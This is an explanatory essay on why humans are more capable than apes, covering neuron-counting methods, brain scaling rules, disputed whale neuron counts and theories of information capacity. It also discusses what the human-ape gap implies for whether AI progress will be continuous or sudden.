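# Why humans are so much more capable than apes, and whether AI should be expected to improve smoothly or suddenly

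## The gap between humans and apes, and why it is used to predict AI

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago. Chimpanzees still live in African forests and fish for termites with sticks, while humans have spread to almost every habitat on land and invented writing, science and computers. Biologists, psychologists and linguists disagree about why humans became so much more capable.

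The question also has practical importance for people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI). If a modest change to an ape's brain was enough to produce science, a modest change to an AI system might bring a comparable leap, perhaps with little warning. If the human advance was gradual, or happened mostly outside individual brains, it is much weaker evidence that AI could make such a leap.

### How large the gap is

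Estimates of when the two lineages split vary. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts the split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, while *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of that brain region, puts it between seven and twelve million years ago. Either span is short compared with the more than 500 million years that animals have had nervous systems.

In that time the human brain grew to about three times the size of an ape's. Bradbury (2005), in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, gives an average of 1,300 grams for humans and 300 to 500 grams for the great apes, whose bodies are similar in size to ours. The anthropologist Chet Sherwood says in Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special* (2018) that the human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's size but uses about 20 percent of its energy.

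It is hard to identify what humans can do with their larger brains that apes cannot. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, reviewed the usual candidates, from tool use to planning to communication, and found at least some elements of each in other animals. Chimpanzees have about 20 types of tool and will use as many as five of them to reach a single goal. Apes will choose a tool they can use only later over a smaller immediate reward. A crow has bent a wire into a hook, and children who have to do this without help do no better than other flexible tool users until they are eight or nine.

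Humans and apes perform differently on some tests. For example, when a single reward could drop from either of two exits, children of three or four learn to hold out both hands, but apes do not. Researchers disagree over what this shows about the ability to imagine the future. Laland and Seed conclude that humans are unusually strong in many areas and that these strengths reinforce each other. They found no single ability that explains the rest.

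### One person, or a whole society

Much of what seems most impressive about humans is the work of societies. In *The Gap is Social*, Tomasello and Moll (2010) describe the gap as a social one, since humans, unlike other primates, live in complex societies that depend on technologies, symbol systems and institutions. They predict that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much like an ape, a conjecture no one could ethically test.

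Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, recounted in *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), is a cruder test. It was the best-equipped expedition Britain had ever sent to the polar regions, but it became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846. When food ran short, the crew abandoned their ships, and all of them died of starvation, scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had by then lived in the area for centuries, and their name for the island's main harbor means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904, asked the Netsilik to teach him to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived with his crew.

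Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik but lacked what the Netsilik had learned, so the story is good evidence that brainpower alone is not enough to survive an Arctic winter. It doesn't show whether a chimpanzee's brain could have learned what the Netsilik knew. Boyd and colleagues grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds. In a later experiment, reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), people and simple computer learners built virtual artifacts. Human reasoning contributed a good deal to the innovations, but groups produced more complex artifacts than any isolated person could in the same time.

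The question of why humans are so much more capable than apes is therefore at least two questions, one about individuals and one about societies. A theory of why one person plans better than one chimpanzee may not explain the moon landings, and a theory of how knowledge accumulates over generations may assume that people can learn that knowledge without explaining why they can.

### Four accounts

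The simplest explanation for the gap is that humans have more neurons than apes. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, puts the human total at about 86 billion, including 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer involved in much of perception, planning and language. On this view, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it follows the same rules as other primate brains but contains more neurons than any of them. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), propose a psychological version of this idea, in which humans gained greater information capacity, meaning how much a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time.

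A rival explanation is that humans are more capable because of their prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps with planning, holding goals in mind and suppressing habitual responses. Sherwood reports in Scientific American that the parts of the cortex involved in abstract thinking have become especially large in humans, and that some of the long-range connections between them are more numerous than in other primates. This gives the explanation some support, but those parts include areas well outside the prefrontal cortex.

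The third account is language. Words let people share plans and memories, and some theorists think they also make new kinds of thought possible. The linguist Noam Chomsky traces language to a single mental operation for combining elements, which would mean that a small change had very large consequences.

The final explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation inherits and improves until they exceed what one individual could invent. Boyd and colleagues defend this explanation with the example of Franklin's crew.

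Laland and Seed point out that the leading theories do not exclude each other, and some researchers deliberately combine them. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents mathematical models in which culture drives the growth of brains. If brains grew that way, there may be no clear answer to whether brains or culture made humans more capable than apes.

### Comparing brains of different sizes, and brains with AI models

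Much of the argument over brains depends on power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed exponent (y = a·xᵏ). The standard example is animals' resting energy use, which grows roughly as body mass to the power 3/4, so a cat with 100 times a mouse's mass burns only about 32 times the energy. Biologists use the word allometry for such regularities, in which the size of one body or brain part changes with the size of the whole.

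Allometry matters because a region can take up a larger share of a brain without evolution having favored that region in particular. Suppose, for illustration, that a region scales as brain size to the power 1.2 across all primates. In a brain three times as large, the region would be 3^1.2, or about 3.7, times as large. Its share of the brain would be about a quarter higher because of the general rule alone. To show that the region is special in humans, a researcher has to show that it is larger than the trend in other primates predicts for a brain of human size.

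AI models, like brains, differ in size and organization. Most current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple units. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another, so they are more like the connections between neurons than the neurons. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the model's errors on a large body of examples. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. Architecture is the organization of a model or brain, as distinct from its size.

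A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the way a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. A common form is

error = E + a·C⁻ᵇ

where C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b come from fitting the data. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the part of the error above the floor by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase would cut what remained by another 11 percent. This is again a power law, and it is perfectly smooth. "Error" here, though, is an average over a great many small predictions, and it need not track any skill that a user of the model would care about.

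### What counts as a sudden change

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives its fullest definition of "discontinuity" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or roughly AI with the breadth of human abilities). A discontinuity is an advance that puts some measure well above its past trend, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement.

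AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a hypothetical example of a discontinuity. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now at 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything above that "large". It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the old trend was clear enough that the new point plainly breaks it.

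The group's real example is computer chess, which it says jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts what seems to be the same jump in 2008 and at four years. It adds that the organization rating the programs had switched to faster computers at about the time a strong new program took the lead, so better software explains only part of the gain. By either estimate, the jump is too small to count as even moderate. The difference between the estimates also suggests that drawing the earlier trend takes a lot of judgment.

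AI Impacts' definition excludes measures that go from zero to something, because otherwise the first scooter ever made would represent infinitely many years of progress in scooters. This exclusion matters a lot for the comparison with apes, since much of what people list as uniquely human also started from zero. For example, the number of scientific theories was zero for every other species, so there is no earlier trend to break.

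It also matters whether a sudden change is in a design, a measured ability, or effects on the world. A design can change suddenly when a mutation alters how a brain develops or an engineer tries a new architecture. Measured abilities include chess ratings and scores on memory tests, and effects on the world include how much territory a species occupies. A sudden change in one of these doesn't guarantee a sudden change in the others. Penicillin was a new kind of treatment, yet AI Impacts found no drop in American syphilis deaths that was more than ten years ahead of the previous trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar.

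Small, steady changes in an underlying quantity can also produce a sudden, large change in outcome, which is called a threshold effect. For example, a ladder that gets an inch longer every year is useless for reaching a window until the year it reaches the sill.

Sudden progress is different from fast progress. A measure that has been doubling every month is growing very fast, but if it keeps doubling at that rate, there is no discontinuity. The growth rate itself can also change. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, by AI Impacts' figures, which is a lasting change of pace in addition to any one-time jump. Takeoff, the forecasters' term for the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming, could likewise follow its trend line exactly and still be over in a year. According to AI Impacts,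 discontinuities matter in particular because they make it easier for one party to gain a decisive lead, or for everything to depend on a single decision to deploy a system.

### From apes to AI

The inference from human evolution to AI can be stated as five premises and a conclusion. AI Impacts discusses closely related arguments under the names "hominid variation" and "brain scaling".

1. Humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees, in ways that would also matter in an AI.
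2. The gain was sudden by the standard of earlier evolution.
3. A small change in the brain, either in its size or in its design, caused the gain.
4. AI models resemble brains closely enough that some similarly small change would bring them a similarly large gain.
5. AI developers will come upon that change in one step, without having collected most of the gain gradually beforehand.

Therefore, AI should be expected to improve suddenly at some point.

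Premise 1 is hard to deny for societies, but applying it to individuals takes more care. Whether premise 2 holds depends on what is measured, because brain mass, stone tools and territory may not have changed together.

The four accounts differ on premise 3. If humans are more capable because they have more neurons, the small change was in size, and its counterpart in AI is more parameters and compute. If the cause was the prefrontal cortex or a new capacity for language, the change was in design, and the counterpart is a new architecture or some other insight. Culture fits the premise least well, because the gain would have built up in society over many generations, although a small change in the brain might still have started the process. AI Impacts considers it unclear whether humans owe their success to better individual intelligence or to better group intelligence, which innovations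 such as language made possible.

Premise 4 leaves open which part of AI development to compare with evolution. AI Impacts distinguishes between the compute used to search for a design, to train a system of that design, and to run the finished system. Natural selection looks most like the search for a design, while childhood looks more like training. Inferring that training will take a short time because evolution did therefore confuses the search for a design with training.

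AI Impacts finds the inference unconvincing as it stands, partly because evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to excel at, and partly because developers who could get outsized gains from more hardware would already be using a lot of it. The group still considers the question open. It says some findings could change its mind, such as a measure of cognitive ability on which individual humans are radically superior to apes, or a quantitative account of how brain size relates to particular skills.

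## The case that humans simply have more neurons

To quantify how brain size relates to ability, we need to know how many cells brains contain, and until the 2000s nobody had properly counted them. Textbooks gave the human brain 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, describes an informal survey of senior neuroscientists that she and Roberto Lent ran in 2007. Most of them thought the numbers were well established, but none could name an original source.

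The view that humans are more capable because they have more neurons is based mainly on Suzana Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts. Primate brains fit more neurons into a given weight than other mammals' brains do, and humans have the largest primate brain. She suspected that this gave humans more neurons than even whales and elephants, whose brains are heavier. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012) also attributes the brain's high energy use to its number of neurons.

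### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Neurons are hard to count because they are branched and tangled, and some parts of the brain hold far more of them than others. In the older method, stereology, researchers cut the brain into thin slices, count the cells inside small sample frames under a microscope, and multiply up to the volume of the whole. Herculano-Houzel and Lent's method, the isotropic fractionator, gets rid of the structure first. ("Isotropic" here means the same throughout.)

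The researcher hardens the tissue with formaldehyde and grinds it in detergent. The detergent breaks the outer membranes of the cells but leaves the membranes around their nuclei intact, as *All brains are made of this* explains, so the result is a liquid full of loose nuclei. A dye that binds to DNA makes them visible. The researcher shakes the liquid until it is uniform, counts the nuclei in a few tiny samples, and scales up to get the total number of cells. An antibody then marks the nuclei that contain NeuN, a protein found in neurons. The number of neurons is

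nuclei per milliliter × milliliters of liquid × fraction of nuclei with NeuN.

Herculano-Houzel took 18 months to perfect her method for counting neurons, according to SAPIENS's profile of her work, *How Human Smarts Evolved*. She then needed only about 15 minutes at the microscope to find that a rat's brain has around 200 million neurons.

The method assumes that no cells are lost in the grinding and that every cell has exactly one nucleus, as *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* notes. It also assumes that NeuN marks neurons reliably. A few types of neuron lack the protein, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* calls them too rare to affect the totals. In side-by-side tests, the fractionator and careful stereology have given similar results. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*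 (2026) mapped the mouse brain by other means and, after scaling its raw figures, arrived at totals close to the fractionator's for most major regions.

### Two ways for a brain to grow

Herculano-Houzel used neuron counts from several species to fit a power law for how a brain's mass rises with its number of neurons. The exponent was 1.550 for rodents and 1.056 for primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent's brain about 35 times heavier (10^1.550), but a primate's only about 11 times heavier (10^1.056). In rodents, the mass per neuron becomes three and a half times as large because the neurons themselves are bigger, while in primates the neurons stay almost the same size.

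Rodent brains grow much faster than their neuron counts, which limits how many neurons a rodent can have. A capybara's brain is 190 times as large as a mouse's but has only 22 times as many neurons, SAPIENS reports. By Herculano-Houzel's rule, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms, about four times as much as a blue whale's, the heaviest brain she lists.

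Her collaborator Jon Kaas thinks the explanation is wiring. Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain, and in rodents the fibers that carry them become longer and thicker throughout. An agouti, a large rodent, has eight times as many cortical neurons as a mouse but 77 times as much white matter, the tissue that contains these fibers. A capuchin monkey also has eight times as many cortical neurons as a galago, a small primate, but only 11 times as much white matter. Kaas suggests that in primates, perhaps 1 percent of neurons handle most long-distance communication, so the rest can stay small.

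The contrast is somewhat smaller in larger samples. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives exponents of 1.130 for primates and 1.291 for a broad range of other mammals. At those rates, a brain with ten times the neurons would be about 13 times heavier in a primate and 20 times heavier in the other mammals. The gap is still wide in the cortex alone, which would be about 12 times heavier in a primate and 38 times heavier in the others. The anthropologist Robert Barton told SAPIENS he was convinced that primates have denser brains, but not yet that they add neurons at a different rate as their brains grow. At that point, Herculano-Houzel had counted neurons in about a dozen of the several hundred primate species.

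### The human brain against the primate rule

Herculano-Houzel left humans out when she fitted the primate rule, so she could test it on them. The test was a demanding one, since a human brain is about 17 times as heavy as a macaque's, and macaques were among the larger-brained monkeys in her original sample. This is how her predictions for a brain of 1.5 kilograms compare with the human measurements:

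| Neurons in | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human brain, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

(She fitted each region separately, so the regional predictions don't add up exactly to those for the whole brain.)

Humans have seven times as many neurons as a rodent with a brain of the same weight would have. Among primates, the number of neurons rises almost in proportion to brain mass, and humans have 92 percent of the neurons this relationship predicts. This is what Herculano-Houzel means by calling the human brain "linearly scaled-up". She does not claim that ability rises in proportion too, or that every brain region keeps the same relative size.

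The match is less impressive than it looks from the totals. Four out of five human neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, so a good prediction for the whole brain is mostly a good prediction for the cerebellum. The cortex, where Herculano-Houzel locates the human advantage, has about a third fewer neurons than predicted. It is also lighter than predicted, at 1,233 grams instead of 1,412, but this explains only part of the shortfall, because by the same rule a primate cortex of the actual weight should have about 22 billion neurons.

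Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, still describe 16 billion as the number to expect in a primate cortex of that mass, which seems generous given that their own prediction from brain weight is 24.5 billion. "Linearly scaled-up" is accurate for the whole brain but only roughly true of the cortex. Still, the shortfall counts against the idea that evolution gave humans more cortical neurons than a larger brain would bring anyway. The human cortex makes up 82 percent of the brain's mass but has only 19 percent of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors differed from other apes in finding enough energy to feed a larger brain. Energy presumably still limits brain size in other apes.

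The human measurements are also shakier than their fame implies. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the 86 billion figure comes from the brains of four men. With a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is

86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion,

where 3.182 is the standard multiplier for a sample of four. The only other whole-brain count Goriely found, made by Lent's group with the same method, covered five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely touch. The women's brains were lighter, but within that group the heavier brains did not have more neurons, and Goriely finds no convincing explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the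 figure, stressing how difficult it is to study human brains after death, but also recommends using such estimates cautiously.

The whole-brain dispute only slightly weakens Herculano-Houzel's argument. The men's range includes the 93 billion neurons she predicted. The rule gives about 81 billion for brains as light as the women's, and the women's average was about a sixth below that. This is a small error when comparing species whose brain weights differ by factors of ten or more.

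Uncertainty about the cortex is more serious. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees have 6 to 7 billion cortical neurons, and gorillas and orangutans 8 to 9 billion. If the lowest human figure were right, people would have only slightly more cortical neurons than gorillas.

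### Why weight and brain-to-body ratio mislead

Brain weight is a poor guide to ability across different kinds of animal, because brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. A capybara's brain weighs 75 grams and a capuchin monkey's 52 grams, but capuchins are much more flexible and inventive. They also have more neurons, with 3.7 billion in the whole brain to the capybara's 1.6 billion, and 1.1 billion in the cortex to the capybara's 0.3 billion. Even among the carnivore species counted, dogs have the most cortical neurons but not the largest brain. A brown bear has only about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for the mass of its cortex.

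Biologists long tried to explain intelligence by brain size, corrected for body size. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, divides an animal's actual brain mass by the mass expected for its body, on the theory that a bigger body needs more brain to run it and only the surplus is available for thinking. Humans score between 7 and 8, the highest of any mammal. But gorillas do better on cognitive tests than capuchins, which have a much higher EQ. Herculano-Houzel adds that the result depends heavily on which species are compared. Against her sample of monkeys and smaller primates, the human brain was only 10 percent away from the size expected for a human body. She concludes that the great apes are the exception, with bodies larger than expected for their brains.

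In 2009, Herculano-Houzel could not yet test the theory on elephants. An African elephant's brain weighs over four kilograms, three times as much as a human's. She calculated that it would contain about 23 billion neurons if it followed the rodent rule and 241 billion if it followed the primate rule, and guessed that the lower figure was closer. When she and her colleagues later counted, they found 5.6 billion neurons in the cortex, about a third of the human number, which fit the theory. But they also found 45 neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, or some 250 billion, which gives elephants roughly three times as many neurons in total as people.

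The elephant is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the animal with the most neurons is the cleverest, though the claim could still hold for cortical neurons alone. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, and Herculano-Houzel's group proposes that any cerebellar neurons beyond that ratio serve movement and sensation, perhaps controlling the elephant's trunk. The proposal is reasonable, but the group made it after seeing the elephant result.

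### Do whales have more cortical neurons than people?

The claim may fail even if it is restricted to the cortex, because some whales appear to have more neurons there than humans do. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology to estimate the number of neurons in the neocortex, which is most of the cerebral cortex, in ten long-finned pilot whales. The average was 37.2 billion, almost twice the human figure from similar methods, and no animal had fewer than 29 billion. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why humans are cognitively superior, at least to whales.

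Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019) estimated that the killer whale has more neurons in its cortex than any other mammal, including humans and pilot whales. They calculated the total by multiplying the density of neurons at four sites in the cortex by the cortex's surface area and thickness.

Herculano-Houzel's side replies that these densities are far too high. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested this on a minke whale, a species for which an earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They cut the cortex of the right half of one brain into 148 blocks, dissolved each block, counted its neurons, and doubled the total. They found 3.2 billion neurons in a cortex weighing two kilograms. The rule for non-primate mammals predicts 3.4 billion, and the primate rule predicts 35.9 billion.

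Mortensen and colleagues blame the older figure on sparse sampling. The earlier team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, which Mortensen and colleagues calculate is less than one per sample frame. They counted about 198 per animal themselves.

The killer whale estimate has a different problem. Ridgway and colleagues' overall density, 16,270 neurons per cubic millimeter, is the plain average of six cortical layers. The outermost layer of a whale's cortex is thick and nearly empty of neurons, so it should be weighted heavily, but a plain average counts it the same as the others. The cell counts also date from the mid-1980s, and Ridgway and colleagues acknowledge that sampling too few cells can produce extreme results.

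Sparse sampling alone does not fully explain the gap, though. If the sampling was random, a count of 200 neurons has a chance error of about 7 percent, far too little to turn 3 billion into 37 billion. Something must have biased the older counts upward, such as sampling the denser spots, or biased the new one downward. If whale neurons took up the NeuN marker poorly, for example, the fractionator would miss them. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues find it reassuring that their count of non-neuronal cells is close to the older study's, but ten billion neurons mistaken for other cells would be hard to notice in a total of 133 billion.

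The low count still seems more likely to be right, because it fits what we would expect from the whale's relatives on land, such as pigs and giraffes. However, it comes from a single minke, which is a filter-feeding whale, while pilot whales and killer whales are large dolphins. Ridgway and colleagues found denser cortex in dolphins than in two other toothed whales, even where the dolphin had the larger brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues extrapolate to 4.7 billion cortical neurons for the killer whale and 3 billion for a close relative of Mortensen's pilot whales. Dissolving one killer whale's brain and counting the neurons would do more to settle the question than further argument about method.

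### How well neuron counts predict performance

The best-known test of what predicts animal intelligence measured self-control. Evolutionary anthropologist Evan MacLean and many co-authors gave 36 species, mostly primates but also some other mammals and seven birds, tasks such as reaching around a transparent barrier for food instead of grabbing straight at it. EQ predicted the scores badly. For instance, squirrel monkeys did far worse than chimpanzees, despite having about the same EQ. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor, although the scores were widely scattered.

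In 2017 Herculano-Houzel reanalyzed the same scores using the number of neurons in the cortex. Neuron count predicted the scores about as well as brain volume had, SAPIENS reports, and it also accounted for the birds, which brain size alone does not explain. A Eurasian jay's brain is smaller than a walnut but has nearly 530 million neurons in the pallium, the closest thing birds have to a cortex. Jays outscored some primates whose brains were five times larger.

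In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated how many neurons *Tyrannosaurus rex* had from the size of its braincase and proposed that it shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Her most prominent critics, a group led by the zoologist Kai Caspar, rejected this in 2024, arguing that neuron counts are too loosely related to behavior to support such inferences. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) restates and extends this criticism. The group has dropped one argument, that whales have more cortical neurons than people without being smarter, because of the new minke whale count.

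Caspar and colleagues do not deny that neuron counts matter, but they object that few studies have tested the link to cognitive ability directly and that some of those have serious flaws. Related species resemble each other in many ways, so treating them as independent data points can make a correlation look stronger than it is. Herculano-Houzel's 2017 analysis did not correct for this. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that both corrected for shared ancestry and used measured neuron counts throughout. It found that neuron counts predicted how often wild birds invent new ways of feeding, whether or not the researchers adjusted the counts for body size.

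Caspar and colleagues also show that body mass accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in neuron counts among mammals and about 90 percent among primates, which suggests that many of a large animal's extra neurons serve its larger body. This is a fair objection to inferring a dinosaur's intelligence from its neuron count, but a weaker one to comparing humans with apes. Gorillas are at least as heavy as people and have perhaps half as many cortical neurons, so the extra human neurons aren't needed to run a bigger body.

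Within a single species, the evidence that more neurons bring more ability is mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and do better on some tests, but studies of laboratory mice found no such benefit, and in humans the link is moderate and differs between men and women. Herculano-Houzel warns against using her rules to compare individual people, since variation within a species may have different causes from variation between species.

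Counting neurons also ignores the differences between them. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues list 1.7 billion cortical neurons for both the giraffe and the rhesus monkey, so the two would be equally intelligent if only the count mattered. They note that a minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer connection points than a giraffe's, and may use much of their energy to produce heat. This should be less of a problem when comparing primates, because their neurons are more alike.

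Even among primates, however, differences in neuron count don't obviously match differences in ability. Baboons have 2.9 billion cortical neurons, gorillas an estimated 9 billion and humans about 16 billion. A gorilla thus has three times as many as a baboon, and a human has less than twice as many as a gorilla, yet the difference in ability is far greater between gorillas and humans. Herculano-Houzel noticed a version of this problem in 2009 when she compared whole brains, where each step was roughly threefold. She suggested that because neurons work in combination, the same proportional increase could add much more ability to a brain that is already large, perhaps with a threshold along the way. She expected this effect but had no measurements to support it. Counting more neurons won't test the idea, because it is about how added capacity produces new abilities.

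## How greater mental capacity could produce new abilities

Humans have two to three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, if the usual counts are right. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that this much more of the same tissue can make the difference between fishing for termites and working out the laws of motion, though it isn't obvious why it should. In their theory, humans gained information capacity throughout the mind, which allowed them to learn rules and patterns that a smaller mind never could. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon agrees with Darwin that humans differ from other animals in degree, but adds that the differences in degree lead to differences in kind.

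### The trouble with single causes

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which credit humans with one special faculty, such as grammar, imitation, insight into other minds or reasoning about relations.

One objection to theories that credit human abilities to one key faculty is that people have to learn language, mathematics and toolmaking. The youngest children know almost nothing of these, so whatever humans inherit must work by making the learning possible. The abilities also have little in common. A faculty for grammar would not help much with making a fishing net, or one for reading intentions with geometry. And since each theory names a different key faculty, most of the theories must be wrong.

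Some theorists respond by proposing a combination of separate adaptations. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that this explanation predicts very little, because anyone can add another adaptation for each new behavior. It also contradicts the theories it combines, each of which holds that humans are ordinary outside one domain.

Their best argument is that people also do better on simple tasks, such as remembering pictures or learning which of two blocks hides food. A special faculty for grammar would not lead us to expect this. The point about learning is weaker, because a special faculty could be a way of learning.

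Evolution could also easily produce a general gain. The cortex forms its neurons before birth, and this continues for longer in humans than in other primates, so a genetic change in timing could enlarge the whole system at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe the result as a denser cortex, but by Herculano-Houzel's counts the human cortex is, if anything, less dense than her rule for primates predicts.

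### How far other animals get

The theory predicts that other species will have some success even at tasks thought to be uniquely human, that they will do measurably worse than humans at simple learning and memory, and that small increases in capacity will sometimes produce new kinds of behavior.

Other species have some success with imitation and language. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching others, but only children copied a three-stage solution. A bonobo with years of language training could tell a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water. It had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which is no more unusual a request but requires keeping more in mind.

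Partial success is weak evidence for a limit on capacity, since almost any theory in which humans evolved from apes would predict some. The pattern of failure is more informative. These animals manage until the task gains another step or another object, as we would expect if their capacity were limited.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) defend an experiment in which bonobos pointed to hidden food more often and more quickly when their human partner did not know where it was. This could mean that bonobos can represent another's ignorance. Royka and Santos argue that the results fit equally well if bonobos represent only what others know.

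### Learning rates and memory

The most striking numbers come from a task called oddity learning, which researchers ran in the 1960s. The learner sees three wooden objects on a board and has to tip over the odd one to find food. After 1,152 trials, chimpanzees and monkeys were choosing correctly 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 33 percent. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. To reach 90 percent took much longer:

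| Learner | Trials to reach 90 percent correct |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

The younger children needed about an eleventh as many trials as the chimpanzees. (Cantlon and Piantadosi write "one fifth", which must be a slip.)

Learning speed in these figures does not follow neuron count in any simple way. If the monkeys were macaques, the chimpanzees had about four times as many cortical neurons as the monkeys but learned only 1.6 times as fast. The children had two or three times as many as the chimpanzees and learned 11 times as fast. Herculano-Houzel expected roughly this pattern for large brains.

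We would also see this if the children had other advantages, and they probably did. A four-year-old can put the rule into words ("pick the different one") and has spent years sorting toys. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that putting rules into words makes species hard to compare, as do differences in motivation and in how each species trades speed against accuracy. They recommend measuring the errors that remain after learning has leveled off, which can reveal an animal that knows the rule but doesn't much care about the reward.

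Another problem is that six-year-olds needed half as many trials as the younger group, even though children do not double their neurons between four and six. Growing up or going to school can evidently halve the number of trials needed, so some of the elevenfold difference between species may have similar causes.

Other learning tasks suggest that species differ in how they learn as well as how fast. In reversal learning, the experimenter keeps swapping which of two objects earns a reward. Apes pick up a general rule, roughly "if it stops working, switch", whereas prosimians, the group that includes lemurs, have to learn each swap as a new fact.

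Memory for pictures differs greatly between species. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in five hours. Pigeons took 700 sessions to learn 1,000, and baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that human memory has 50 times the capacity of a baboon's. That estimate may be based on a measurement for baboons but an extrapolation for people, because some researchers think a person could retain 200,000 pictures, which is about 50 times the baboons' total. Species also forget at different rates. On one test, pigeons forgot about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys about three times as fast as people.

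Together, the comparisons support the second prediction, but they do not show that a single quantity accounts for all the differences, which range from threefold to fiftyfold. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that nobody can yet measure information capacity directly. Until someone can, researchers risk inferring it from the same performances it is supposed to explain.

### A worked example

The third prediction matters most for AI, and Cantlon and Piantadosi support it with a model of how a learner finds rules. The learner looks for the shortest description of what it has seen. If it finds a rule shorter than the data, it has found a pattern; otherwise it can only memorize the data.

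Suppose the data are the letters abbabbabb, and the learner can already do two things, pair items and repeat them. It can then build the sequence in three steps:

- pair(b, b) gives bb
- pair(a, bb) gives abb
- repeat(abb, 3) gives abbabbabb

Written as one rule, this is

repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3).

The rule has seven symbols if each letter, number and operation counts as one. This measure is cruder than a real model would use, but it is enough to show the effect. A learner with room for only three letters sees abb, which takes fewer symbols to store than the rule. With room for six letters, it sees abbabb, and memorizing the letters still takes fewer symbols, six compared with seven. With room for nine letters, the rule is shorter, at seven symbols compared with nine. With room for thirty, the comparison would be seven with thirty.

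The learner's memory grew by three letters at each of the first steps, but its ability grew unevenly. With six letters, it had only a list and couldn't predict what came next, but nine letters gave it a rule that it could use to continue the sequence forever.

Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a version with more operations on every possible sequence. For sequences of up to four or five items, there was generally no rule shorter than the data, so even an ideal learner would find hardly any patterns with a memory that small. In the simplest case, ABAB, a learner that sees only AB or ABA can't tell that AB repeats. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts, and a mind that can't hold all four at once can't compare the two pairs.

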